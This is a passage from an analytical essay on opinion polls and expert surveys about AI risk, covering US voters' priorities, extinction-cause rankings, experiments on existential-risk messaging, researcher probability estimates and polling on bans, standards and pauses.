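GZERO Media adds that loss of human control, job losses and misuse were among the most common fears, and that many respondents described AI "taking control". At least some of the concern is therefore about something like disempowerment. Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society. Nigerians were the most optimistic, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. People who expect AI to improve society can still want humans to stay in charge, but they probably feel less urgency about it.

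### The midterm elections of November 2026

Senior congressional staffers did not expect AI to decide many votes in the midterms. In a spring survey, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that 93 percent of them put inflation among the three issues that would matter most to voters. Six percent named AI or data centres, with almost no difference between the parties.

Polls in the autumn had similar results. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities in Gallup's poll. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that an AP-NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. On election day, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country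 and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy, which left about 3 in 10 for all other issues combined.

A month earlier, 84 percent of registered voters had called the economy very important to their vote, according to Hartig's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). Both that figure and AP-NORC's 8 in 10 for keeping AI under human control come from ratings, in which people can call every issue important. A campaigner who compares the 8 in 10 with the 4 in 10 for the economy could make human control look twice as important to voters as the economy.

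AI did affect the elections through data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from exit polls that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Large majorities opposed building one in their community. Most opponents voted for Democrats. Most Republicans were also opposed, but still voted overwhelmingly for their party's candidates.

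This opposition had grown quickly. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the public was evenly split on data centres in September 2025. An issue connected with AI can evidently become important to people within about a year. But people can see a data centre, and someone who opposes one because of their electricity bill may never have thought about extinction.

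### AI among the possible causes of extinction

Pollsters can also limit the comparison to possible causes of human extinction. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) gave 1,128 US adult citizens from its opt-in panel a list of such causes and let them pick up to three that they thought most likely.

| Cause | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Climate change | 34% | 56% | 12% |
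| A pandemic | 26% | 35% | 19% |
| A meteor or asteroid | 22% | 19% | 25% |
| Robots or AI | 16% | 12% | 18% |
| A volcano or tsunami | 15% | 14% | 17% |
| A religious apocalypse | 12% | 5% | 19% |
| The bees dying out | 11% | 11% | 13% |

Fear of climate change may have led some Democrats to leave AI off their lists, but this can't be the main reason for AI's low score. Respondents made only about 2.1 choices on average, and at least three in ten could have made another. Younger adults were also more likely to choose AI, with 21 percent of those under 30 doing so compared with 11 percent of those 65 and over.

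The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation concerned with public awareness of extinction risk from AI, asks people to name three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. Respondents rank the events from most to least probable and have no list to choose from. Anyone who mentions AI, "robots" or "computers" counts as aware of the risk, but "technology" does not count. The organisation recruits 300 adults in the United States through Prolific, the opt-in panel that Rethink Priorities used.

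| Survey | Share naming AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| After the summer of 2026 | 34% |

If these were random samples of 300, the margin of error on the latest figure would be about 5 points. Chance could easily explain the rise from 12 to 15 percent, but probably not either of the two later rises. The organisation does not consider the 34 percent figure very meaningful on its own, because some participants did not take the questions seriously and others contradicted themselves. The trend is better evidence, because the same faults affected every survey. But the people who take surveys on Prolific may have changed since 2022.

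In December 2025, 24 percent of the Observatory's respondents named AI unprompted, even though only 16 percent of YouGov's had picked it from a list that August. The difference may be partly because the Observatory asks for three answers, while many of YouGov's respondents gave one or two. If they had all given three, with the extra choices spread in the same proportions, AI would have reached about 23 percent in YouGov's poll.

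Both questions mention extinction, so the answers can't show how often people think about it. Someone who names AI third, after nuclear war and an asteroid, may not have worried about any of them for years.

### Whether warnings of extinction crowd out other harms

Some critics fear that warnings about extinction are so effective that they draw attention away from harms AI already causes. The essay *Big bang, low bar* disputes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

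Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this fear in three experiments with 10,800 people from Prolific. All three ran in the United States, in February, May and June 2024, and the May experiment also included Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with opening lines about AI's catastrophic risks, others read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and others read five about its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines differed in content rather than style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

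The table shows how the ratings of people who had read about catastrophe differed from the control group's. The P value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. It is adjusted here because the researchers tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
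| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
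| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was somewhat more capable of existential harm, but generally did not make them take immediate harms less seriously. The exception was a drop in perceived impact in May, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and was not reproduced in the larger June experiment. Judging by the P value, the June result is hard to reconcile with a true drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

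Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to groups at random, so the headlines very probably caused the reliable differences. But people can raise one rating without lowering another, whereas newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. Warnings about extinction could therefore displace other subjects in the news and in politics even if no reader became less worried about bias. The experiments also can't show what years of such coverage would do. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

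Participants in the June experiment thought that AI was less capable of causing existential harm than immediate harm, and that existential harm was less likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, although one would expect a catastrophe for all humanity to score higher than job losses. Perhaps they gave any serious harm a high score, leaving little room on the scale for anything worse.

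### Whether warnings of extinction move people to act

Trippenbach and colleagues have the opposite worry, that talk of extinction leaves people unmoved. In October 2025, they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind.

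Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling. A simple way to score a message is

(times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown.

Each message in this test appeared about 3,500 times, enough to detect fairly small differences. Jobs was the best-performing theme overall, children also did well, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, but ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

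However, each time people pick the most compelling message they also pick the least compelling, so the scores average about zero however persuasive the messages are. One theme would have ranked first and another last even if all 18 messages had persuaded people to act, or if none had. The test can therefore show that people found the messages about jobs more compelling than those about extinction, but not that the extinction messages failed to persuade anyone.

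Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say about extinction. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, pulled down the average for mental health. Poor wording could have lowered the average for existential risk in the same way. The agreement between groups doesn't rule this out, because every group read the same messages. Respondents who fear an AI-designed virus may also have preferred the messages about weapons.

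Participants also didn't have to take any action. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The most compelling theme might therefore lead more people to take classes than to sign petitions.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI. They also discuss a possible counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which affected opinion on nuclear weapons by showing a nuclear war. They argue that the danger did not feel abstract because many people then remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

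They conclude that campaigners should start with jobs, children and relationships, and turn the resulting pressure into general rules such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. Such rules could later also help against catastrophic risks. They concede that the plan could get no further than shallow measures, such as age limits for chatbots.

### The case for naming extinction plainly

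The Existential Risk Observatory disagrees, and argues that greater awareness of extinction risk makes serious regulation much more likely. It reports that people aware of the risk in its past studies often supported far-reaching measures such as a government-mandated pause. This is weak evidence that awareness creates support, because a general fear of AI could produce both. Some people unaware of the risk also supported such measures.

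The Observatory's trend is a better argument. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that three years of prominent warnings had not mobilised the public. Since then, the share of the Observatory's participants who name AI as a possible cause of extinction has risen by ten points. But the Observatory suspects that faster AI progress and news about rogue AI over the summer caused the latest increase. If so, that increase also fits Trippenbach and colleagues' view that people respond more to concrete events than to abstract warnings.

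Hoes and Gilardi's experiments show that a few headlines can make people take existential risk more seriously, but The Argument's poll gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. If people who already expect extinction hardly rank AI higher than anyone else does, persuading more people may mostly add to the 25 percent who expect extinction but vote on other issues. Supporters of plain warnings can reply that a small, determined group is often enough in politics, and that even 2 percent of registered voters is a few million people.

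They can also argue, as Bengio does, that so great a loss deserves attention even if it is improbable, and this argument does not depend on what persuades voters. If an AI catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, even the one-in-a-thousand chance that Karin gave it would amount to 8 million deaths on average. A campaign only about jobs may also succeed without reducing the danger that worried the campaigners, because a government could pay for retraining and consider the matter closed.

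A better test of the two strategies would randomly assign people to read about jobs, extinction or neither, then count how many sign a real petition or call a legislator that week and again some months later. Hoes and Gilardi's measures included a petition for responsible AI development, but their article focuses on the ratings.

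## Asking the experts

Most people have never studied how AI systems work, so they often ask experts how dangerous these systems could become. But no profession specialises in human extinction by AI. Machine-learning researchers understand how companies train AI systems, but usually know no more than other educated people about the wars, epidemics or political crises through which a catastrophe might unfold. Employees of the leading companies see the newest models first, but their income depends on those models. Specialists in AI safety have thought about the danger longest, but many chose the field because they were already worried. Forecasters with a proven record have mostly earned it by predicting nearer, more ordinary events.

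Surveyors must also decide whether to ask experts how probable a catastrophe is, how much priority the problem deserves or which policy they favour. As with the public, an expert's answer to one of these questions doesn't determine their answers to the others. A researcher who puts the risk at 30 percent may still oppose a pause because they fear a less careful country would take the lead.

Experts are busy, and most of them ignore surveys. If the few who answer are unusually worried about extinction, or unusually annoyed by talk of it, inviting more experts won't correct the bias.

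### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The best-known attempt comes from AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. In October 2023, the team emailed people who had published the year before at any of six leading venues, such as the NeurIPS conference. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15 percent) responded.

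The invitation described the subject only vaguely, to avoid especially attracting people with strong views on AI risk. A trial with a $50 reward had brought in substantially more responses, so the researchers offered the reward to everyone. They looked for signs that non-response had distorted the answers and found none that would change the results much. They write that a response rate of about 10 percent would be typical for a mailing of more than 20,000.

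Each respondent who reached the part about extinction saw one of three questions, chosen at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which is close to what people mean when they talk about preventing extinction or disempowerment.

| What would cause the outcome | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
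| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could destroy or disempower humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the median was twice as high for loss of control, and with so many respondents, the difference between the means is unlikely to be due to chance. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

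The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. Depending on the wording, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more.

Grace and colleagues also asked about the long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But nearly half of these optimists put the chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at 5 percent or more, which is a higher risk than people would accept from an aeroplane.

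### Agreeing on the work but not on the odds

Despite this disagreement about probabilities, 70 percent of respondents thought society should give AI safety research more priority than it does now. Since at most 51 percent put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 10 percent or more, roughly a fifth must have wanted more safety research while putting the risk below 10 percent.

The low response rate is less of a problem here than it seems. Non-respondents may care less about safety, but as long as 47 percent of them want to give it more priority, so does a majority of all the researchers contacted.

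The definition of safety research is a bigger problem. It covered any AI research aimed mainly at reducing risks, and the examples included making algorithms easier to interpret and studying how to maximise the public benefits of AI, along with "long-term existential risks". When asked separately about possible harms, 86 percent of respondents said the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Some of the 70 percent may therefore have been thinking of harms like these.

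Another question dealt more directly with the fear behind the goal. Respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Fifty-four percent said the argument points to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought the problem was harder than others in AI. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. Perhaps they expected it to become urgent only later, or saw no promising way to begin.

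The researchers were split fairly evenly on the pace of AI progress. When asked which speed over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 percent chose a slower one, 27 percent the current one and 38 percent a faster one. A call for a slowdown would therefore have divided them, whereas most would have supported a call for more safety research.

None of these questions covers whether respondents want to prevent extinction or disempowerment. It may be safe to assume that the general public does, but it is less safe to assume this of AI researchers, whose ranks include Richard Sutton, who advises against resisting succession by AI. One more question in the next survey would show how many of his colleagues agree with him.

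### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The 2023 answers predate most of the AI systems that people use today. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the results of a 2024 survey should be out soon.

The level of concern also depends on which AI experts one asks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of AI experts; "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Many of the respondents had had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, and those least familiar with them were also the least concerned. Learning about the arguments may have made people more worried, or worried people may have been more inclined to learn about them. Grace and colleagues similarly noticed that participants who had thought more about AI risks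 seemed to give higher probabilities.

The most recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. Its members include AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. A separate group is made up of superforecasters, most of whom qualified by forecasting accurately in tournaments on world politics. Members put more effort into their answers than respondents to an ordinary poll do. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys and wrote explanations of their forecasts.

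In May and June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. Members answered separately for two scenarios. In one, AI progresses slowly and is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the other, it progresses rapidly and by 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' median probabilities from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

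| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Comparing this result directly with the 5 percent from 2023 would be misleading, because the newer question counts disasters that most of humanity would survive but leaves out a permanent loss of control in which few people die. The answers do show how much the experts' fears depend on the speed of AI progress. In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress raises the risk because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into protective measures.

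Members also estimated the risk of such a catastrophe from any cause, so their answers can be used to test the ranking in the extinction statement. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert attributes about two thirds of the risk this century to AI. If it is slow, the share is about 30 percent. An expert with these views would have good reason to place AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, even if progress were slow.

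### Experts and the public on the same questions

The public and experts usually answer different questions in separate surveys, so a gap between their answers may come from the wording. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing both groups' answers to the same questions. Pew Research Center interviewed 5,410 adults from its probability panel in August 2024. It also surveyed AI experts in the United States.

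Fifty-six percent of the experts but only 17 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over the next 20 years. Fifty-one percent of the public and 15 percent of the experts were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Both groups nevertheless wanted more personal control over AI and worried that there would be too little regulation.

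The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the same 20-year impact in the spring of 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that 57.5 percent of experts and 42 percent of the public expected it to be positive. The experts' figure is almost the same as Pew's, but the public's is 25 points higher. Americans had probably not become more hopeful, since Quinnipiac's polls suggest the opposite. The gap may exist because people who agree to fill in long forecasting surveys like technology more than others do, or because the two surveys offered different answer options.

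The experts are optimistic about AI but still see a substantial risk of disaster. The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median was 62 percent for experts, 70 percent for superforecasters and 35 percent for the public. The public is more pessimistic about AI in general but considers such an event less likely.

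Much of the public's gloom seems to be about everyday life. Two thirds of the public members thought that AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 39 percent that it would make them worse at making difficult decisions. Experts agreed about relationships, but were much more hopeful about decisions. The gaps that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* singles out, on employment, the economy and healthcare, are also about everyday life. If most of the public's unease is of this kind, an expert who talks about extinction and a voter who complains about AI may both be "concerned about AI" but worried about different things.

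Anthropic found an even sharper contrast in August 2026, when it put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its staff and to 10,980 US adults from an opt-in panel. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that 91 percent of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. Over half of the staff thought AI would by then be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work, compared with 5 percent of US workers.

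The real gap is probably somewhat wider. Members of the public could answer that they didn't know, and 12 to 21 percent did, depending on the question. The researchers left these people out. If we count them, the share of all adults who expected a Nobel-level discovery falls to between 31 and 34 percent. The staff had no such option, though they could skip a question.

Sacher and colleagues found that the two groups reasoned from their expectations in much the same way. In both groups, people who thought AI would do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups also largely agreed about what AI could already do, but they disagreed about what it would be able to do in four years.

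The survey covered capabilities and work, so it doesn't show whether staff and the public would also reason alike about extinction. But it suggests one reason why insiders and outsiders misunderstand each other. Somebody who expects AI to remain a useful assistant has little reason to fear that it will take power from humanity. If that person came to expect what Anthropic's staff expect, their fears might change even if what they want stayed the same. The staff could also be wrong. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply to Anthropic in the first place.

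### Experts selected for concern

In surveys, AI safety leaders give much higher probabilities than AI researchers do. In February 2026, the organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. The median was 25 percent among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers. That is five times the researchers' median for the next 100 years, but the organisers warned that the group was self-selected, and few people go to such a summit if they consider the risk negligible.

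Self-selection is even stronger at a public lecture. At the Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Kestin and Soares asked the audience a question adapted from the 2023 survey. The median answer was already between 40 and 60 percent before the event began.

The summit's figures are still useful because they show how much people who share a goal can disagree. Participants' probabilities ranged from 5 to 95 percent, and they also differed on what they were estimating. One would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they are today no longer existed. Another thought that extinction was unlikely and that permanent disempowerment was quite possible but might not be bad.

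A high probability also did not lead participants to want more work on every part of the problem. They said whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into addressing various dangers. Seventy-three percent wanted more for preventing humans from seizing power with the help of AI. On average, they leaned slightly towards putting less into preventing a takeover by AI systems themselves, mostly because of the answers from those who expected human-level AI later. Such answers depend on how much effort a danger already receives, so someone can consider AI takeover terrible and still think the next dollar would do more good elsewhere.

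### What a list of signatures shows

An open letter is a poor measure of expert opinion because nobody knows how many people declined to sign it. More than 350 people had signed the extinction statement when it came out. Grace and colleagues counted about 21,800 researchers who published at their six venues in a single year. Even if all the signatories had been among them, and many were not, they would have made up only 1.6 percent of the total. Most of the researchers were probably never asked to sign, so the signatures don't show whether nearly all of them agreed with the statement or nearly all rejected it.

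The people who do sign are also unlikely to be typical. Organisers begin with colleagues they expect to agree, and those colleagues pass the letter on to friends. Someone who agrees with only half of the text can't say so. Famous names also make a letter more influential, but their answers get no extra weight in a survey. Yoshua Bengio signed the extinction statement and also took part in Grace and colleagues' survey, where his answers counted as much as those of a doctoral student with one paper.

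A signature shows that a particular person is willing to defend a view in public, which an anonymous survey can't. One signature from Geoffrey Hinton is enough to refute the claim that no serious scientist worries about extinction. A signature is stronger evidence of sincerity when the signatory risks something by speaking out. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out that earlier resignations came with similar warnings, but that this time some of Anthropic's important current employees agreed in public that the race between AI companies could end in disaster. They were criticising their own employer. It would take a survey to find out how many of their colleagues agreed.

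The 2023 letters seem to have had little effect on how likely experts think extinction is. Grace and colleagues asked two of their extinction questions in 2022, before the extinction statement and ChatGPT, and again a year later. The median answers were 5 and 10 percent both times. Only about 150 people answered each question in 2022, so the surveys could have missed a modest shift.

### Whether the probabilities mean anything

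The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to putting any probability on existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that none of the three ways to estimate a probability works here. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but there are no past human extinctions or similar events to count. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but no comparable theory predicts what an advanced AI will do. The third way is personal judgement, and they see no reason to trust anyone's judgement about an event of this kind.

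A good forecasting record wouldn't help much, because it is hard to tell who is good at predicting rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1 percent chance and another gives each a 0.1 percent chance. Even if 1 percent is correct, there is a 37 percent chance that none of the disasters happens (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37), in which case the forecaster whose estimates were ten times too low would look more accurate.

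Grace and colleagues themselves report some of the best evidence for this objection. Their respondents have no known skill at forecasting, and experts in other fields have often predicted badly. Small changes in wording also changed the answers a great deal. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but they gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI in two formats. Those who first saw the odds of other unlikely events gave estimates almost a million times lower.

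It isn't clear which of an expert's estimates a survey should record. Hinton has given more than 50 percent as his own impression of the risk, but 10 to 20 percent after taking account of what other people think. If many experts adjust their answers this way, averaging them counts some opinions several times.

Grace and colleagues reply that the average of many unreliable guesses can be fairly accurate, at least in other contexts, and that AI researchers are among the people best placed to guess. But averaging won't remove the error if all the guesses err in the same direction.

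Recent forecasts about AI progress offer a partial test. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to need 27 years to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward, but it took just under three. People who worry about AI have done better on some shorter-term questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines forecasts from a group in which three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes from human-level AI. The group's median predictions for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that forecasters can extrapolate from past test scores but have no such history for extinction.

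The error about mathematics shows that experts can be badly wrong, but it is hardly reassuring. They underestimated the pace of progress, and the experts of 2026 consider a catastrophe about five times as likely if progress is rapid.

The objection that there is no sound method for arriving at 5 percent also applies to low estimates, such as that of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who has put the risk below 0.01 percent. A government that does nothing is relying on a low estimate.

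Narayanan and Kapoor still favour policies that would be worthwhile whether the risk turned out to be large or negligible, and think that a government needs better grounds than a contested guess before restricting what people may do. More money for safety research could easily meet that standard, but a ban on superintelligence would meet it less easily, because its drawbacks are easier to justify the more likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

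## Measuring which means people would accept

A pollster who asks people whether they support a pause on AI development leaves them to guess what would happen without one and what its downsides would be. One person may assume that the alternative is no rules at all, and that a pause would delay next year's chatbots. Another may assume that safety inspectors would oversee AI instead, and that a pause would help China's army. These two people could share the same fears and values and still give opposite answers. People can also support several incompatible measures, as some did in the Future of Life Institute's survey.

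Pollsters can learn more about which measures people would accept by making them choose between measures, or by stating in the question what a measure would require people to give up. They can also run a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of rules whose features vary at random.

### A ban, standards or nothing

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels to choose between three policies, two at a time. It reported a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. In each cell of the table, the first number is the share who chose the first policy and the second is the share who chose the other. The rest were not sure.

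| Choice | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78–8 | 82–7 | 77–9 | 74–8 |
| A ban or no regulation | 63–17 | 73–11 | 56–24 | 60–17 |
| Standards or a ban | 66–21 | 64–26 | 69–18 | 66–19 |

Support for the same ban was therefore 63 or 21 percent, depending on the alternative. At least 42 percent of voters (63 minus 21) chose the ban over no regulation but not over standards, or at least two thirds of the ban's supporters in the first question. The institute thinks these voters were rejecting a lack of regulation more than calling for prohibition.

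Most voters preferred standards to each of the two alternatives, and at least 44 percent (78 plus 66, minus 100) chose standards both times. If people had answered consistently, between 44 and 66 percent would have chosen standards in a question with all three options.

The descriptions of the policies, which the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives in full, help to explain these results. The ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than today's, until research had proved that such systems would be safe. Many people would call that a pause, and it is much milder than a permanent prohibition. Under "no regulation", users would be solely responsible for illegal activity and the companies that make AI would face no new rules. Few people would find that attractive, even if they generally dislike regulation.

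The standards sound best because they would require companies to build in guardrails that stop people from making bioweapons with AI and keep the AI itself from "evading human control". Someone who takes this at face value has no reason to want a ban as well, since the standards would already remove the danger. But a law can require companies to prevent something that they don't know how to prevent. According to the institute's own report, researchers have long treated the reliable shutdown of AI as an open problem. A voter who knew this might have answered the third question differently.

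None of the three questions mentions a drawback of standards or of a ban, such as slower medical research or an advantage for China. The institute's report says that most policy questions paired each option with its strongest objection, but these three did not. In several others that did include arguments from both sides, 71 percent supported compulsory safety tests before release, 65 percent a formal government review, 59 percent government testing for national security risks, and 55 percent shared safety standards with other countries. These figures are lower than the 78 percent for standards, but the measures also differ, so the objections may not be the reason.

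The institute also has an interest in the outcome. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), a release about an earlier survey, announces in its headline that battleground voters want AI guardrails and says in its text that voters "want lawmakers to act". An organisation with that message benefits when guardrails beat both extremes. But the institute published its complete questionnaire, so readers can see that it gave guardrails the most appealing description.

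Its report also understates how much the parties differ. It gives the widest gap between Democrats and Republicans in the study as 11 points, on export controls. The gap on choosing a ban over no regulation is 17 points, although most Republicans chose the ban.

### Naming the price

In the United States, the most common objection to slowing AI down is that China would overtake the country. President Trump opposes a slowdown for this reason, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). The article also reports that 67 percent of adults disapprove of how he handles AI, though many of them would probably disapprove of anything he did.

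Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of the 2,702 registered voters polled by Change Research in April 2026 preferred stricter regulation even if it meant giving up the American lead in AI. This is better evidence than answers to a question that leaves China out, but it tests voters' commitment to regulation only if they believed it could lose the country its lead and minded losing it.

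Many Americans don't believe the United States has a lead in AI to give up. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a late-June survey of 3,488 adults from a probability panel, 12 percent thought the United States was more advanced than China in developing AI, 36 percent thought China was ahead, 18 percent thought the two were level and 33 percent were not sure.

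Many others would not much mind losing the lead. In the same Pew survey, 43 percent called it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, 34 percent called it somewhat important, and 22 percent called it not too important or not at all important. The first two groups total 77 percent, close to the 79 percent in Gallup's survey who consider it important to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many of that 79 percent may want to win the race but be willing to give up little for it.

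Some groups also value leadership in AI more than others. Fifty-four percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats considered it extremely or very important, as did 56 percent of people aged 65 and over but only 26 percent of those under 30. When a question includes a warning about China, supporting controls on AI is therefore a bigger sacrifice for an elderly Republican than for a young Democrat, even if both want equally badly to keep AI under control.

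Other polls have been vaguer about what people would give up. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77 percent wanted companies to take their time over AI and "get it right the first time", even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23 percent wanted speed, even if it led to mistakes. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports the Fox News poll in which respondents preferred careful development to a race with countries like China by about four to one. In August 2026, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 59 percent favoured strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25 percent favoured minimal regulation to promote innovation.

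A Politico poll, which the firm Public First conducted among 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September 2026, included a stronger option, a pause in AI development. The Express Tribune reports that 48 percent thought AI was already "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted it to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. The last column of the table leaves out everyone who chose neither side, because some polls made it easier than others to avoid choosing.

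| Poll | Cautious option | Result | Cautious share of those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balara, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully | about 80–20 | about 80% |
| Axios, May 2025 | Develop it slowly and get it right | 77–23 | 77% |
| Rutgers, August 2026 | Regulate it strictly | 59–25 | 70% |
| The Express Tribune, September 2026 | Pause development | 48–31 | 61% |

The cautious option won in every poll, but by a smaller margin when it involved a greater commitment. Almost anyone can favour care, and "get it right the first time" is easy to agree with, though 23 percent still rejected it. Supporting a pause means accepting that you will forgo something. Even so, calling AI "good enough" may have made that sacrifice seem small, since it implies that people already have most of what they need. The polls also differ in date and sample, so the wording of the cautious option may not account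 for the whole decline.

The 48 percent in Politico's poll also had only one alternative, which was to carry on. The September polls from CBS News and Quinnipiac University suggest that some of these people would have been content with a slower pace.

Kamala Harris's voters and Donald Trump's differed more over the pause than over the danger. They were 10 points apart on whether there was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 14 points apart on the pause, though the difference between those gaps is small enough to be chance. According to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 58 percent of Harris's voters wanted a pause and 28 percent wanted to keep building, compared with 44 and 40 percent of Trump's. Trump's voters were thus almost evenly divided on the pause, but not on the risk. Landymore concludes that Americans largely agree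 on the threat but are split on how to tackle it.

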